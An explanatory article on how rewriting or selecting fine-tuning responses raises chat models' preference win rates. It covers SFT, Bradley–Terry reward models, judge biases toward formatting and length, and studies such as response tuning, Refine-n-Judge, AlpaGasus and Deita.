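# How curated training responses change user preference for chat models, and how the gain is measured

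## Response distributions and preference scores

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people's messages. Its developer starts with a large model that can continue almost any text, then trains it further on example answers. The length, layout and friendliness of those examples carry over into the answers users see. Developers often compare chat models by having people or other models choose between two answers. A developer can therefore raise a model's score in these comparisons by rewriting or selecting the example answers. The meaning of such a gain depends on what the training changes and what the score measures.

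### From continuing text to answering

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pre-training, the developer adjusts the model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The result is a pre-trained model, or base model. It can reproduce much information, but it does not reliably answer questions.

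Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, shows the difference further training makes by giving two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model after further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The text that goes into a model is the prompt, usually written x, and the text that comes out is the response, y.

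Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step from a base model to a chat model. The developer collects prompts with good responses and joins each pair into one sequence, with special markers to show where the prompt ends and the response begins. Training then uses the same next-token prediction as pre-training, with one change: the model reads the prompt, but its predictions of the prompt's own tokens do not count. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an early study of openly available fine-tuning data, wrote this rule as a formula, and An and Kim (2024), in *Response Tuning*, use nearly the same one:

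L = −Σᵢ δᵢ · log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is the i-th token in the sequence, and p is the probability the model assigns to it given the tokens before it. The switch δᵢ is 1 for response tokens and 0 for prompt tokens. L is the loss, which training minimizes. A response token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.30.

The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. *CODEBLOCK* (2026), a paper on a more selective method for computer code, points out that every response token counts towards the loss in standard SFT. These tokens include the digits of a date, the asterisk that opens a bullet point and the exclamation mark after a greeting. A developer who rewrites a thousand plain paragraphs as cheerful lists therefore changes the training target, even if every fact stays the same.

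### The response distribution

A chat model does not store one fixed answer to each prompt. Chat software commonly draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many different responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A model's response distribution is the range of responses it tends to give, with their relative frequencies. A training dataset also has a response distribution. For example, 60% of its responses might contain a list. SFT moves the model's distribution towards the dataset's.

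The general manner of a model's responses is distinct from their match to particular prompts. Averaging p(y | x) over all the prompts the model receives gives the general manner, including typical length, how often lists appear, and usual tone. The match is how responses change with the prompt, so that a question about omelettes gets an answer about omelettes.

An and Kim separated learning what responses look like from learning which response belongs to which prompt. They deleted the prompts from the training data and fine-tuned base models on the responses alone. The models still answered questions, and across three training sets, human raters accepted 84% of the responses from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and 90% of those from the larger Gemma-2-9B. An and Kim conclude that base models largely acquire the ability to follow instructions during pre-training.

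That conclusion needs qualifying, because ordinary paired training still gave better results. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of model, the response-only version of Gemma-2-9B had a length-corrected win rate of 40%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one response-only Llama model scored 43.59, while its paired counterpart scored 51.02. Pairing could also affect how often a model refuses unsafe requests. With 100 refusals mixed into 1,000 responses from the Alpaca dataset, Llama-3.1-8B refused on average 82% of unsafe requests after paired training and 46% after response-only training. With 500 refusals and a different dataset, LIMA, it refused 77% after paired training and 85% after response-only training.

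An and Kim trained a model without prompts, using excerpts from news articles that GPT-4o had edited into a conversational tone. When asked how bees make honey, the model explained it in one short paragraph, in the concise style of its training texts. So a model can learn a style from the responses in a dataset even when it learns nothing from them about the questions users will ask.

### Counting votes

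In a pairwise preference, a judge, either a person or a language model, sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. The method suits prompts with no correct answer to check against, such as Lambert's example of a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. He also notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, break a preference dataset into four parts:

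- the distribution of prompts, p(x)
- the response distribution of one competitor, p(y₀ | x)
- the response distribution of the other, p(y₁ | x)
- the probability that the judge prefers y₁ to y₀ on that prompt.

An experimenter can choose the prompts and competitors directly, but the judge's probabilities depend on the setting in which the experimenter collects the votes.

The win rate is the average of those probabilities over prompts and responses. Evaluators estimate it by counting wins, usually treating a tie as half a win. If model B wins on 110 of 200 prompts, ties on 20 and loses on 70, its estimated win rate is (110 + 10) / 200, or 60%.

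The mix of prompts can decide which model wins a preference comparison. Suppose judges prefer model B to model A on 80% of requests for advice and 40% of mathematics problems. B wins 60% of the time if the prompts are split evenly between the two types, but only 48% of the time if four-fifths of them are mathematics problems.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that a win rate is the only kind of evaluation that fits preference data without extra assumptions, given two conditions. On a single prompt with two fixed responses, a higher chance of being chosen must mean a higher score. Each prompt and response must also count in proportion to how often it occurs. An evaluator may first transform the preference probabilities, as long as their order stays the same. The proof supports win rates as a faithful summary of votes, but no theorem about votes can establish whether they track accuracy.

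### From votes to scores

A win rate compares two models. To rank many models, or to give a single response a grade, researchers need to turn votes into scores, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces it to the matching of players in games. Each competitor gets one number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

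P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give each side a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them, and a score has meaning only relative to others on the same scale.

The formula also predicts the results of pairings that no judge has seen. Zhang and Ranganath give an example in which A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1 and about 2.33 to 1, and Bradley–Terry multiplies them, so A should beat C at 3.5 to 1, or about 78% of the time. Real judges may vote differently. They might even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no three scores can reproduce. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) takes this weakness as its starting point.

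The same formula underlies most reward models. A reward model reads a prompt with a response and returns a single number. To build one, a developer typically takes a language model, replaces its next-token output with a small layer that produces a score, and trains it on pairs in which a judge chose one response and rejected the other. The loss for each pair is

−log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))]

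where each r is the score that the model gives to a response. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 the loss drops to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 the loss rises to 2.13, so training pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones.

A developer can then score millions of responses without collecting more votes, and use the scores to help select training responses or as a target for further training. But the reward model learns whatever predicted the judges' choices, including bad reasons for preferring a response. Lambert stresses that the chosen response need not be correct, because it only had to look better than the alternative, and sometimes both were wrong.

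### How a surface feature can decide a vote

A surface feature is a property of a response that can change while its information stays the same. Take an invented prompt, "How do I keep cut apples from going brown?", and two answers to it. One is a plain paragraph:

Apples go brown when an enzyme in the flesh reacts with oxygen. You can coat the slices with lemon juice, then keep them in a sealed container in the fridge.

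The other is a friendly list:

> Good question! Apples go brown when an enzyme in the flesh reacts with oxygen. Here's what to do:
>
> - **Coat** the slices with lemon juice.
> - **Keep** them in a sealed container in the fridge.
>
> Enjoy your snack!

Both responses give the same cause and the same two steps, and neither is more accurate. If seven out of ten judges choose the list because it is quicker to scan or sounds warmer, its win rate on this prompt is 70%. A reward model trained on many votes like these will give higher scores to lists and greetings, and a developer who selects training responses by that score will get a model that writes more of them. Some of the seven may have good reasons, since a cook with wet hands may well find a list easier to use, but the votes don't record the judges' reasons.

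*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) documents real cases of this kind with GPT-4 as the judge. In one, GPT-4 ranked a correct mathematical solution below a slightly more rigorous one. After the researchers put parts of the lower-ranked solution in bold, GPT-4 ranked it first. They picked the case to illustrate the effect, so it shows that formatting can change a ranking but not how often it does.

Preference scores also depend on whether raters read or hear the responses, even when the words are the same. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), some raters read pairs of responses and others listened to them. The widest disagreement among the 100 prompts was over a request for an interesting fact about fishes. Readers preferred a response with three elaborated facts, by 82.2 points to 47.8, while listeners preferred one with a single fact, by 90.7 to 58.2.

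The way text appears on the screen can affect votes. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that the same stored answers won 57% of their decisive votes when the text appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters who rejected the instant version called it less complete and more often incorrect.

### What a preference gain claims

A reported 60% win rate for model B over model A means that the judges chose B's responses more often than not, given the prompts and instructions used. Different judges, prompts or instructions could change the number.

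The figure alone does not show that B is more accurate or more useful. Judges who know the subject and check the facts tend to reward accuracy, so a preference gain among them is some evidence that B is more accurate. The evidence is much weaker when judges skim two fluent answers on an unfamiliar subject. An evaluator has to check B's statements against known answers to find out whether it makes fewer mistakes, and test whether people get more done with it to find out whether it is more useful.

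Developers usually start by rewriting or selecting the training responses, sometimes using a reward model, and fine-tuning a base model on them. For comparison, they train a second copy of the same base model on the original responses. Both models then answer a set of prompts that neither saw in training, and judges compare the answers pair by pair. An evaluator computes a win rate from the judges' votes, and often a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote equally long responses. A company with a live product can also run an A/B test, randomly assigning users to one version or the other and comparing what they do.

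## Rewriting the responses a model is trained on

In response refinement, a person or another language model rewrites each training response, for example to make it clearer or friendlier, but leaves the prompts unchanged. Experiments that omit the prompts show why rewriting responses can have a large effect.

### How much a model learns from responses alone

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, a later version of the *Response Tuning* paper described above, give the full results of training on responses without prompts. They call the method response tuning. They applied it to four base models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B, and Mistral-7B-v0.3 from the French company Mistral AI. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The responses came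 from three datasets with very different authors:

- Alpaca has 52,000 responses. An and colleagues used a cleaned version in which GPT-4 wrote them.
- Dolly has 15,000 responses, all by human annotators.
- LIMA has 1,000 responses, which its creators wrote themselves or selected from sources such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit.

For each combination, An and colleagues also trained a counterpart on the usual pairs of prompts and responses. Three undergraduates then rated the models' answers to 805 test prompts as excellent, sufficient or not acceptable. They rejected 94% to 99% of the base models' answers before fine-tuning. After response tuning they rejected 2% to 18%, depending on the model and dataset, and after paired training 1% to 14%. Training on responses alone therefore produced most of the change from unusable to usable answers.

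Including prompts in training helped more when a request had detailed requirements. InFoBench, a set of 500 test prompts, breaks each request into requirements and measures the share that a model meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them after paired training on Alpaca and 69% after response tuning. One test prompt was a request for exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas. An and colleagues also noticed that paired models were sometimes better at choosing a format, such as a numbered list for a brainstorming request.

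*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that LIMA achieved strong results in 2023 with only about 1,000 carefully selected examples. Hewitt and colleagues ran response-only training on LIMA at about the same time as An and colleagues. Their response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons with a version trained on instruction-response pairs, while the base model won 2.4%.

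Response tuning probably works because the base model can already match responses to prompts. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B gave the right response to a prompt a higher probability than a response to some other prompt in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after paired training on LIMA. But the base model gave all such responses a low probability compared with other kinds of text. Response tuning raises the probability of text that looks like an answer, and the model's existing ability to match responses to prompts makes it favor an answer that fits.

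Hewitt and colleagues then trained models on a single kind of task. A Llama model trained only on poems still won about 23% of comparisons with the paired model, and models with such narrow training could write biographies and recipes on request. They kept the style of their training data only when a prompt resembled the training prompts, so a developer who rewrites the responses to cooking questions may see little change in the answers to legal ones.

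Training the news model from the previous section was in effect a small rewriting experiment, since GPT-4o had edited all 1,000 of its training excerpts. The model's answers were concise, but GPT-4 rated them less deep and less helpful than those of a Llama model trained on LIMA's responses alone. On a five-point scale, they scored 2.47 against 3.03 for depth and 3.20 against 3.80 for helpfulness. The difference in factuality was much smaller, 3.75 against 3.87.

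### Rewriting for clarity, structure and tone

An and colleagues went on to test whether better-written responses would produce a model that a judge prefers. Their rewriter was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large chat model from Meta. It received the user's request, the original response and instructions on three qualities:

- **Clarity:** be direct and easy to understand, and avoid complex language.
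- **Structure:** put the content in a logical order that the user can follow.
- **Tone:** be friendly and engaging, as in a pleasant conversation.

An and colleagues prompted the rewriter to look briefly for weaknesses in the response and then write an improved version. The prompt did not include an instruction to keep the facts unchanged, and they do not describe checking whether the facts stayed the same.

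They rewrote all three datasets this way. They then trained each of the four base models on the refined responses, once with prompts and once without, and compared each resulting model with a counterpart trained on the original responses, for a total of 24 comparisons. The version of GPT-4 used in AlpacaEval, an automated test of chat models, judged the comparisons. The results are length-controlled win rates, and a figure above 50% means that the judge preferred the model trained on refined responses.

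| Base model | Training data | Alpaca | Dolly | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompts and responses | 53.37% | 68.75% | 62.88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Responses only | 49.39% | 66.09% | 63.48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompts and responses | 56.30% | 65.29% | 59.56% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Responses only | 46.79% | 70.49% | 58.73% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Prompts and responses | 56.02% | 60.17% | 62.78% |
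| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Responses only | 50.37% | 61.52% | 52.71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Prompts and responses | 52.16% | 69.81% | 64.28% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Responses only | 52.52% | 69.35% | 66.81% |
| **Average** | | **52.1%** | **66.4%** | **61.4%** |

The refined model won more than half the time in 22 of the 24 comparisons. An and colleagues give no margins of error, so the results close to 50% are weak evidence individually, but the gains for Dolly and LIMA are large and appear with every base model. They are also about as large without prompts as with them; for Dolly, the average was 66.0% with prompts and 66.9% without. This is consistent with the gain coming from the responses themselves and not depending on a better match with the prompts.

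Alpaca is the exception, and An and colleagues suggest that its responses had little room for improvement because they were written by GPT-4, which had itself learned from human feedback. Their other results are consistent with this explanation. When GPT-4 graded the Llama models trained on the original pairs, it gave the Alpaca model 4.22 out of 5, the LIMA model 3.88 and the Dolly model 3.54. The lower the grade, the more rewriting helped. The grades fall in the same order for the other three base models.

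However, GPT-4 wrote Alpaca's responses, gave these grades and judged the final comparisons. It may favour text that resembles its own, in which case Llama's rewriting would have moved Alpaca's responses away from the style GPT-4 favoured. The undergraduates' ratings give a different order for the datasets. On average, the undergraduates rejected about 4% of the answers from the paired Dolly models and about 7% from the paired LIMA models. Dolly may have had the most room for improvement only by GPT-4's standards, but acceptability is a low bar, so these ratings can't settle the question.

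### What the rewriting changed

One of the LIMA prompts asks why airlines turn off the cabin lights during take-off and landing. The original response opens with the safety reason. The refined one opens with a reminder that readers may have noticed the lights going down on a flight, and it addresses them as "you" throughout. Both include the main facts, which are that passengers' eyes adjust to the light outside, exit signs are easier to see, and the crew can spot a fire more easily from a dark cabin. But the refined response drops the original's example of a fire on the port side, which would rule out evacuation on that side. It also omits the point that window blinds must go up whatever the light outside.

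The differences are larger in the models' own answers. An and colleagues print two answers to a question about caring for a wooden table, both from Llama-3.1-8B after response-only training on LIMA. One version was trained on the original responses and the other on the refined ones.

| Part of the answer | Trained on original responses | Trained on refined responses |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | One line that introduces some tips | A sentence on why care matters, then a line introducing a step-by-step guide |
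| Layout | Five bullet points | Seven numbered steps under two headings |
| Dust and dirt | Wipe along the grain with a soft, dry cloth | Sweep or vacuum daily, and dust with a dry cloth because damp ones leave marks |
| Spills and stains | Wipe up at once and avoid harsh cleaners | Blot at once, and treat stains with water, vinegar and dish soap |
| Heat | Use trivets or coasters, because heat can crack the wood | Use a trivet or pad to prevent marks and discoloration |
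| Humidity | Keep the room between 40% and 50% | No advice |
| Finish | Refinish the table regularly | Apply wood polish and wait at least 30 minutes |
| Covering | Use a tablecloth when the table is not in use | Use a tablecloth or pad against scratches and spills |
| Chairs | No advice | Keep chairs and other furniture at least a foot away |
| Closing | None | A sentence about keeping the table beautiful for years |

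Only the changes to the opening, layout and closing are purely stylistic. The refined model's answer is also about 50% longer and gives different advice. It no longer mentions humidity, refinishing or the direction of the grain, and it adds polish, vinegar and a rule to keep chairs a foot from the table. Some of the new advice is doubtful. The answer warns against damp cloths but then recommends a watery cleaning mixture, and the rule about chairs would make a dining table hard to use.

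Changing a model's style can easily change its content, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it. After a heading about protecting the table, it is likely to give different advice than it would after a plain bullet point. A judge who prefers the refined answer may therefore like its headings, its friendlier tone or its extra steps, and the win rate does not separate these reasons.

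### What the experiment did not test

An and colleagues had human raters compare response-tuned models with models tuned on instruction-response pairs, but they used only GPT-4 to compare refined and original training data. Their finding that refinement improves "user preference" is therefore based on GPT-4's judgments. Having people compare responses to even a few hundred of the same prompts would show whether they agree.

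The experiment also changed clarity, structure and tone together, so it can't show whether, say, a friendlier tone accounts for most of the gain, or whether one of the three changes made the answers worse while the others compensated. To find out, a researcher would need three more versions of each dataset, each with only one quality changed. For a further version, the same Llama model could answer every prompt from scratch, without style instructions. If that version did just as well, the gain would come from imitating a stronger model, and the style instructions would have added little.

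An and colleagues also leave open whether refining the data changed the models' accuracy. They tested the models trained on the original data for general knowledge and mathematics, and had GPT-4 grade the factuality of their answers, but they do not report these results for the models trained on refined data.

Finally, GPT-4 may favour the rewriter's style regardless of the response's quality. Research on self-preference, a model judge's tendency to favour its own responses, suggests that style can contribute to this bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured the bias before and after rewriting the responses in another style. The bias score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. Some bias remained in each case, so the content of the responses probably contributed too. An and colleagues used different models as rewriter and judge, so GPT-4 could not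 have been favouring its own responses on Dolly and LIMA. But it might still prefer any chat model's prose to that of annotators and forum users. Using several judges from different companies would help to test this.

### Rewriting until the judge objects

Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Refine-n-Judge*, a paper first posted in August 2025, did use several judges. They also addressed a weakness of one-step rewriting, which is that a new version of a response may be worse than the old one. Their method works as a loop:

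1. A language model reads a prompt and a response and writes feedback on the response.
2. The same model uses the feedback to write a new version.
3. The same model compares the two versions for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance.
4. If it prefers the new version, the loop starts again from there. If it prefers the old one, the loop stops and keeps it. The limit is ten rounds.

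Without the comparison in step 3, the responses tended to become wordier, and later versions were often no better than earlier ones. The ninth rewrite beat the sixth only 40% of the time. The comparison made progress more reliable, but it worked best when the differences were large. When Cayir and colleagues repeated the comparisons, the model always chose the first rewrite over the original response. By the end of the loop, it chose the version it had kept over the one it had rejected only about half the time.

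The loop could correct facts as well as style. In one test, the model had to find the acronym for a title, a task with a definite right answer. It got 74.8% right in one attempt and 81.2% after the loop had worked on an initial answer. Accuracy was one of the loop's criteria, whereas An and colleagues' rewriting prompt did not mention it.

For the main experiment, Llama 3.3-70B rewrote the responses to about 78,000 prompts from the training data of Tülu 3, the open model mentioned earlier. Most responses went through only one or two rewrites. Cayir and colleagues then fine-tuned two Llama chat models on the final versions and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on the original responses. The table shows how often each of four model judges preferred the model trained on rewritten responses.

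| Judge | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| Gemini | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude | 62.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 69.3% | 72.1% |

The paper's introduction gives higher figures for GPT-4 as a judge, 70% for the smaller model and 75% for the larger, and does not explain the difference. The detailed results are safer to use because the other judges' votes are in a similar range.

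All four judges, none of them human, preferred the refined models, so the gain does not depend on GPT-4's judgments alone. But Llama 3.3-70B, which had rewritten the training responses and decided which rewrites to keep, gave the refined models their highest win rate at both sizes. For the smaller model, that win rate was almost seven points above the average of the other three judges. This would be expected if a judge favours the style of a rewriter from its own model family, although four judges are too few to prove it.

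The gains were smaller on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each model with a version of GPT-4 instead of its twin. Refinement raised the 8B model's length-controlled win rate from 34.8% to 37.5%, and the larger model's from 51.7% to 54.3%. The direct comparisons imply much larger gains. If the refined 8B model beats its twin 61.6% of the time, and the twin beats GPT-4 34.8% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the refined model will beat GPT-4 about 46% of the time. The same calculation predicts about 70% for the larger model.

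One possible explanation is length. Cayir and colleagues describe a length correction for AlpacaEval 2.0 but not for the direct comparisons, so longer answers may have won votes there. Another is that two versions of the same model give similar answers, so small differences in presentation decide many votes. Against GPT-4, larger differences in content may matter more. Under either explanation, a model can win 60% or 70% of comparisons with another version of itself but improve much less against an outside opponent.

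### When people prefer the text but not the model

Studies show that people often like rewritten text. In *LLUMI* (2026), participants compared Reddit comments offering mental health support with versions that a model had revised, and preferred the revised version in 355 of 424 comparisons (83.7%). The preference was weaker in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), which tested scientific writing. Raters tended to find the model's versions clearer and more exciting, but they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases and often had no clear preference.

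These participants judged the rewritten text directly. A model trained on such text must apply what it learned to new prompts, and the benefit may not carry over. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few tests of this with human judges. Annotators read answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and marked the reasons. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, which produced 277 pairs of original and fully revised answers.

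The researchers first fine-tuned the Llama model on the revised answers with ordinary SFT. They then trained the resulting model with preference fine-tuning, which uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Each pair contained an original answer and its revision, with the revision treated as the better response.

Four people compared the resulting models on 40 new prompts, and the researchers turned their votes into Elo scores. These are Bradley–Terry strengths on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points usually means odds of 10 to 1. The unchanged model scored 1383 and the SFT model 1377, so fine-tuning on the rewritten answers brought no gain. The model trained on pairs scored 1612. On the usual scale, it would beat the SFT model about 79% of the time. Scores from a judge based on GPT-4 followed the same pattern, at 1355, 1353 and 1617.

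SFT may have failed here because the Llama model had already written most of the text in each revised answer. Training on that answer raises the probability of every token in it, including tokens unrelated to the annotators' complaints. Training on a pair of answers also teaches the model which version to avoid, which concentrates the training on the passages that changed.

The result is compatible with the gains that An and colleagues found. They rewrote between 1,000 and 52,000 responses and started from base models, which had no settled way of answering. CH-Wang and colleagues had only 277 responses and started from a finished chat model. Cayir and colleagues also started from chat models but used about 78,000 prompts and found gains, so dataset size may matter more than the starting point.

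### Checking the rewrites

Other researchers have rewritten training responses to make fine-tuning more stable rather than to raise a judge's ratings. A model can lose existing abilities if it trains on text very unlike its own, so they move the responses closer to what the model would have written.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) replaces expert solutions with the model's own responses where possible, for problems with a correct answer. The model first tries to solve each problem itself, and if any attempts are correct, one of them becomes the training response. Otherwise, the model is given the expert's solution and retells it. The retelling is used if it is correct, and if not, the expert's own text stays in the dataset. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trains a separate rewriter and tests each rewrite for consistency with the original answer. If a rewrite fails the test, the original is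 kept.

A developer who rewrites responses for clarity or tone could use this safeguard, which An and colleagues' method lacks. It is easiest to apply when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code. Advice on caring for a table has no single correct answer, so the check would have to compare the two versions claim by claim and flag anything the rewriter added, dropped or changed.

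### How closely a model copies its training responses

Rewriting a dataset changes the response distribution that SFT trains toward, but the trained model does not reproduce that distribution exactly, partly because of how SFT sets the target for each token. As *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) explains, SFT assigns a probability of 1 to the token that comes next in the training response and 0 to every other token. If a response opens with "Good question", the target after "Good" is only "question", even though "point" would work just as well.

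In theory, these all-or-nothing targets average out. Suppose that the same opening occurs 100 times in the data and that "question" follows in 60 cases. If the model gives "question" a probability of p, its average loss at that point is

−0.6 · log p − 0.4 · log(1 − p)

when it gives the rest of the probability to the tokens in the other 40 cases, in the right proportions. This is smallest when p is 0.6, so the ideal model would reproduce the frequencies in the data. In practice, almost every sequence of more than a few words occurs only once. The model has to estimate the frequencies from similar sequences, and its estimates are imperfect.

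Small errors can then build up. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct text so far. When it answers a user, it has to continue from its own text, which may already contain an unusual word or a clumsy opening that never appeared in the training data. Its next prediction is then less reliable, and so is the one after that. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, studied this drift in whole responses. They turned each response into a list of numbers, called features, that represent its content and structure. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the average features of the model's responses and the features of the response in the data. On average, this measured loss has two parts:

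measured loss = the model's mismatch with the data + the natural variation in the data

The second part exists because a prompt can have many good responses, so even a perfect model would not always match the one in the dataset. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model fine-tuned on programming answers, the measured loss grew as responses got longer. Jelassi and colleagues attribute part of this growth to SFT, though they expect some even from a perfect model because longer responses vary more. Training directly on the mismatch gave lower measured loss at every length and higher accuracy than SFT. Their tests covered programming and translation, so the size of the effect in ordinary conversation is still unknown.

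The blog post *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (Rosmine, 2026) gives a more visible example from general prose. Rosmine fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 185,000 web texts and compared their writing at several temperatures with 2,000 human texts that the models had not seen. Temperature controls how a model picks its tokens. At 1.0 it follows the model's probabilities exactly, and lower values favour the most probable tokens. The table shows the share of texts with two kinds of flaw.

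| Source of the text | Three sentences in a row start with the same word | Contains non-English characters |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| SFT, temperature 0.7 | 53.3% | 1% |
| SFT, temperature 0.8 | 43.8% | 3.2% |
| SFT, temperature 0.9 | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| SFT, temperature 1.0 | 16.3% | 36.45% |
| Distribution fine-tuning | 18.6% | 8.1% |

None of these temperatures brought the SFT model close to the human texts on both measures. Low temperatures made it repetitive, and a temperature of 1.0 put stray characters in more than a third of its texts. The last row shows the author's method, distribution fine-tuning, which trains a model to match the training data as a whole instead of one example at a time. A model judge preferred the resulting texts to human ones 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for the best SFT setting at the same model size.

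These figures come from one person's unreviewed work. The method is proprietary, so other researchers can't test it, and the texts it produced still contained stray characters far more often than human ones. The evidence that SFT misses its target is stronger than the evidence for this remedy, because Jelassi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Even matching the dataset exactly would not guarantee good answers, because the dataset itself may have defects, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) points out.

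Temperature also affects how to interpret the refinement experiment. An and colleagues generated their models' answers with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Suppose 60% of the refined responses to a certain kind of question open with a friendly remark. A model that learned this proportion perfectly would open that way 60% of the time at a temperature of 1.0, but could do so every time with greedy decoding. The frequency of lists and greetings in a rewritten dataset is therefore only a rough guide to how often the trained model will produce them.

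## Selecting responses by score

A developer can also change the response distribution by choosing which responses the model trains on, without rewriting any. This requires a score for each response, which may come from a reward model, a model judge or a word count. The developer can use the scores to filter an existing dataset, keep the best of several responses to each prompt, or build pairs of better and worse responses for preference fine-tuning.

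An invented example shows how selecting by score can go wrong. A model gives four responses to the question "Can I freeze cooked rice?" An expert would give them the quality marks below, but the developer sees only the scores from a reward model. Each score equals the quality mark plus 0.01 for every word in the response.

| Response | Words | Quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
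| B | 60 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| C | 120 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| D | 200 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

The reward model ranks D first, although D has the lowest quality. Keeping only responses that score 7.5 or more would leave C and D, and raise the average length from about 103 words to 160.

### Filtering by a quality score

In *AlpaGasus*, an early example of filtering, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate the 52,002 responses in the original Alpaca dataset for accuracy, from 0 to 5. These responses came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4. The researchers kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5 and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on them.

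GPT-4 rated the resulting models higher than models trained on the full dataset on all four sets of test prompts. The resulting models also beat models trained on 9,000 random examples, so the gain did not come merely from using less data. Three people then compared the larger models' answers to 160 prompts. By majority vote, the model trained on filtered data won 63 times, tied 64 times and lost 33 times, a win rate of 59% if each tie counts as half a win.

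ChatGPT had rated the responses for accuracy, but training on the filtered data did not increase the models' knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the smaller model scored 38.78 with the filtered data and 40.86 with the full dataset. The larger model scored 46.12 and 47.89, respectively. Scores on three other tests rose by less than one point with filtering.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, noticed that ChatGPT gives most examples similar scores when it rates them one at a time. For their method, Deita, they instead had ChatGPT improve each of 2,000 responses five times in a row and then score all six versions together. They trained a small model to predict these scores and another to predict how complex an instruction is. Deita favours examples with high scores but skips any that are too similar to those already selected.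 A Mistral-7B model trained on 6,000 such examples performed about as well as models trained on more than ten times as much data.

Liu and colleagues also tested the quality scorer separately. They picked 6,000 examples with each of several rules, fine-tuned a LLaMA model on each set, and had GPT-4 grade the models' answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

| Selection rule | Stronger pool of data | Weaker pool of data |
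|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| ChatGPT's direct scores | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Trained quality scorer | 6.19 | 5.67 |

ChatGPT's direct scores, the kind that Chen and colleagues used, did worse than random selection in both pools. The comparison slightly disadvantages the direct scores, because Liu and colleagues scored only 50,000 examples from each pool this way to save money. On samples of that size, the trained scorer reached 5.85 and 5.29.

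In the weaker pool, picking the longest responses worked almost as well as using the trained scorer. The scorer may have learned partly to measure length, since ChatGPT was told to add depth and detail when improving the responses.

### Filtering by length

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected 1,000 Alpaca examples solely for having the longest responses. GPT-4 preferred a Llama-2-7B model trained on them to one trained on LIMA's hand-picked examples in 46.3% of comparisons, and the reverse in 28.3%. The long-response model also beat a model trained on all of Alpaca and one trained on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT scored highest. In a separate test, people preferred it to the full-Alpaca model in 71.0% of 425 comparisons.

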